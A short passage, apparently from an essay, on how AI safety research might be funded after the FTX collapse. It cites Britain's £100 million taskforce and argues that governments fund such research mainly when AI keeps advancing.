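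Governments could replace some of the lost grants. In April 2023, five months after FTX failed, Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce that grew into its AI Security Institute and hired senior researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI. The amount was comparable to everything the Future Fund had promised.

However, British ministers were responding to rapid progress in AI, not to the loss of charitable funding. If a future crash followed disappointing models, politicians might decide that the dangers had been exaggerated too, and be less willing to pay for safety research. They would be more likely to fund it if AI kept improving while private funding ran out.
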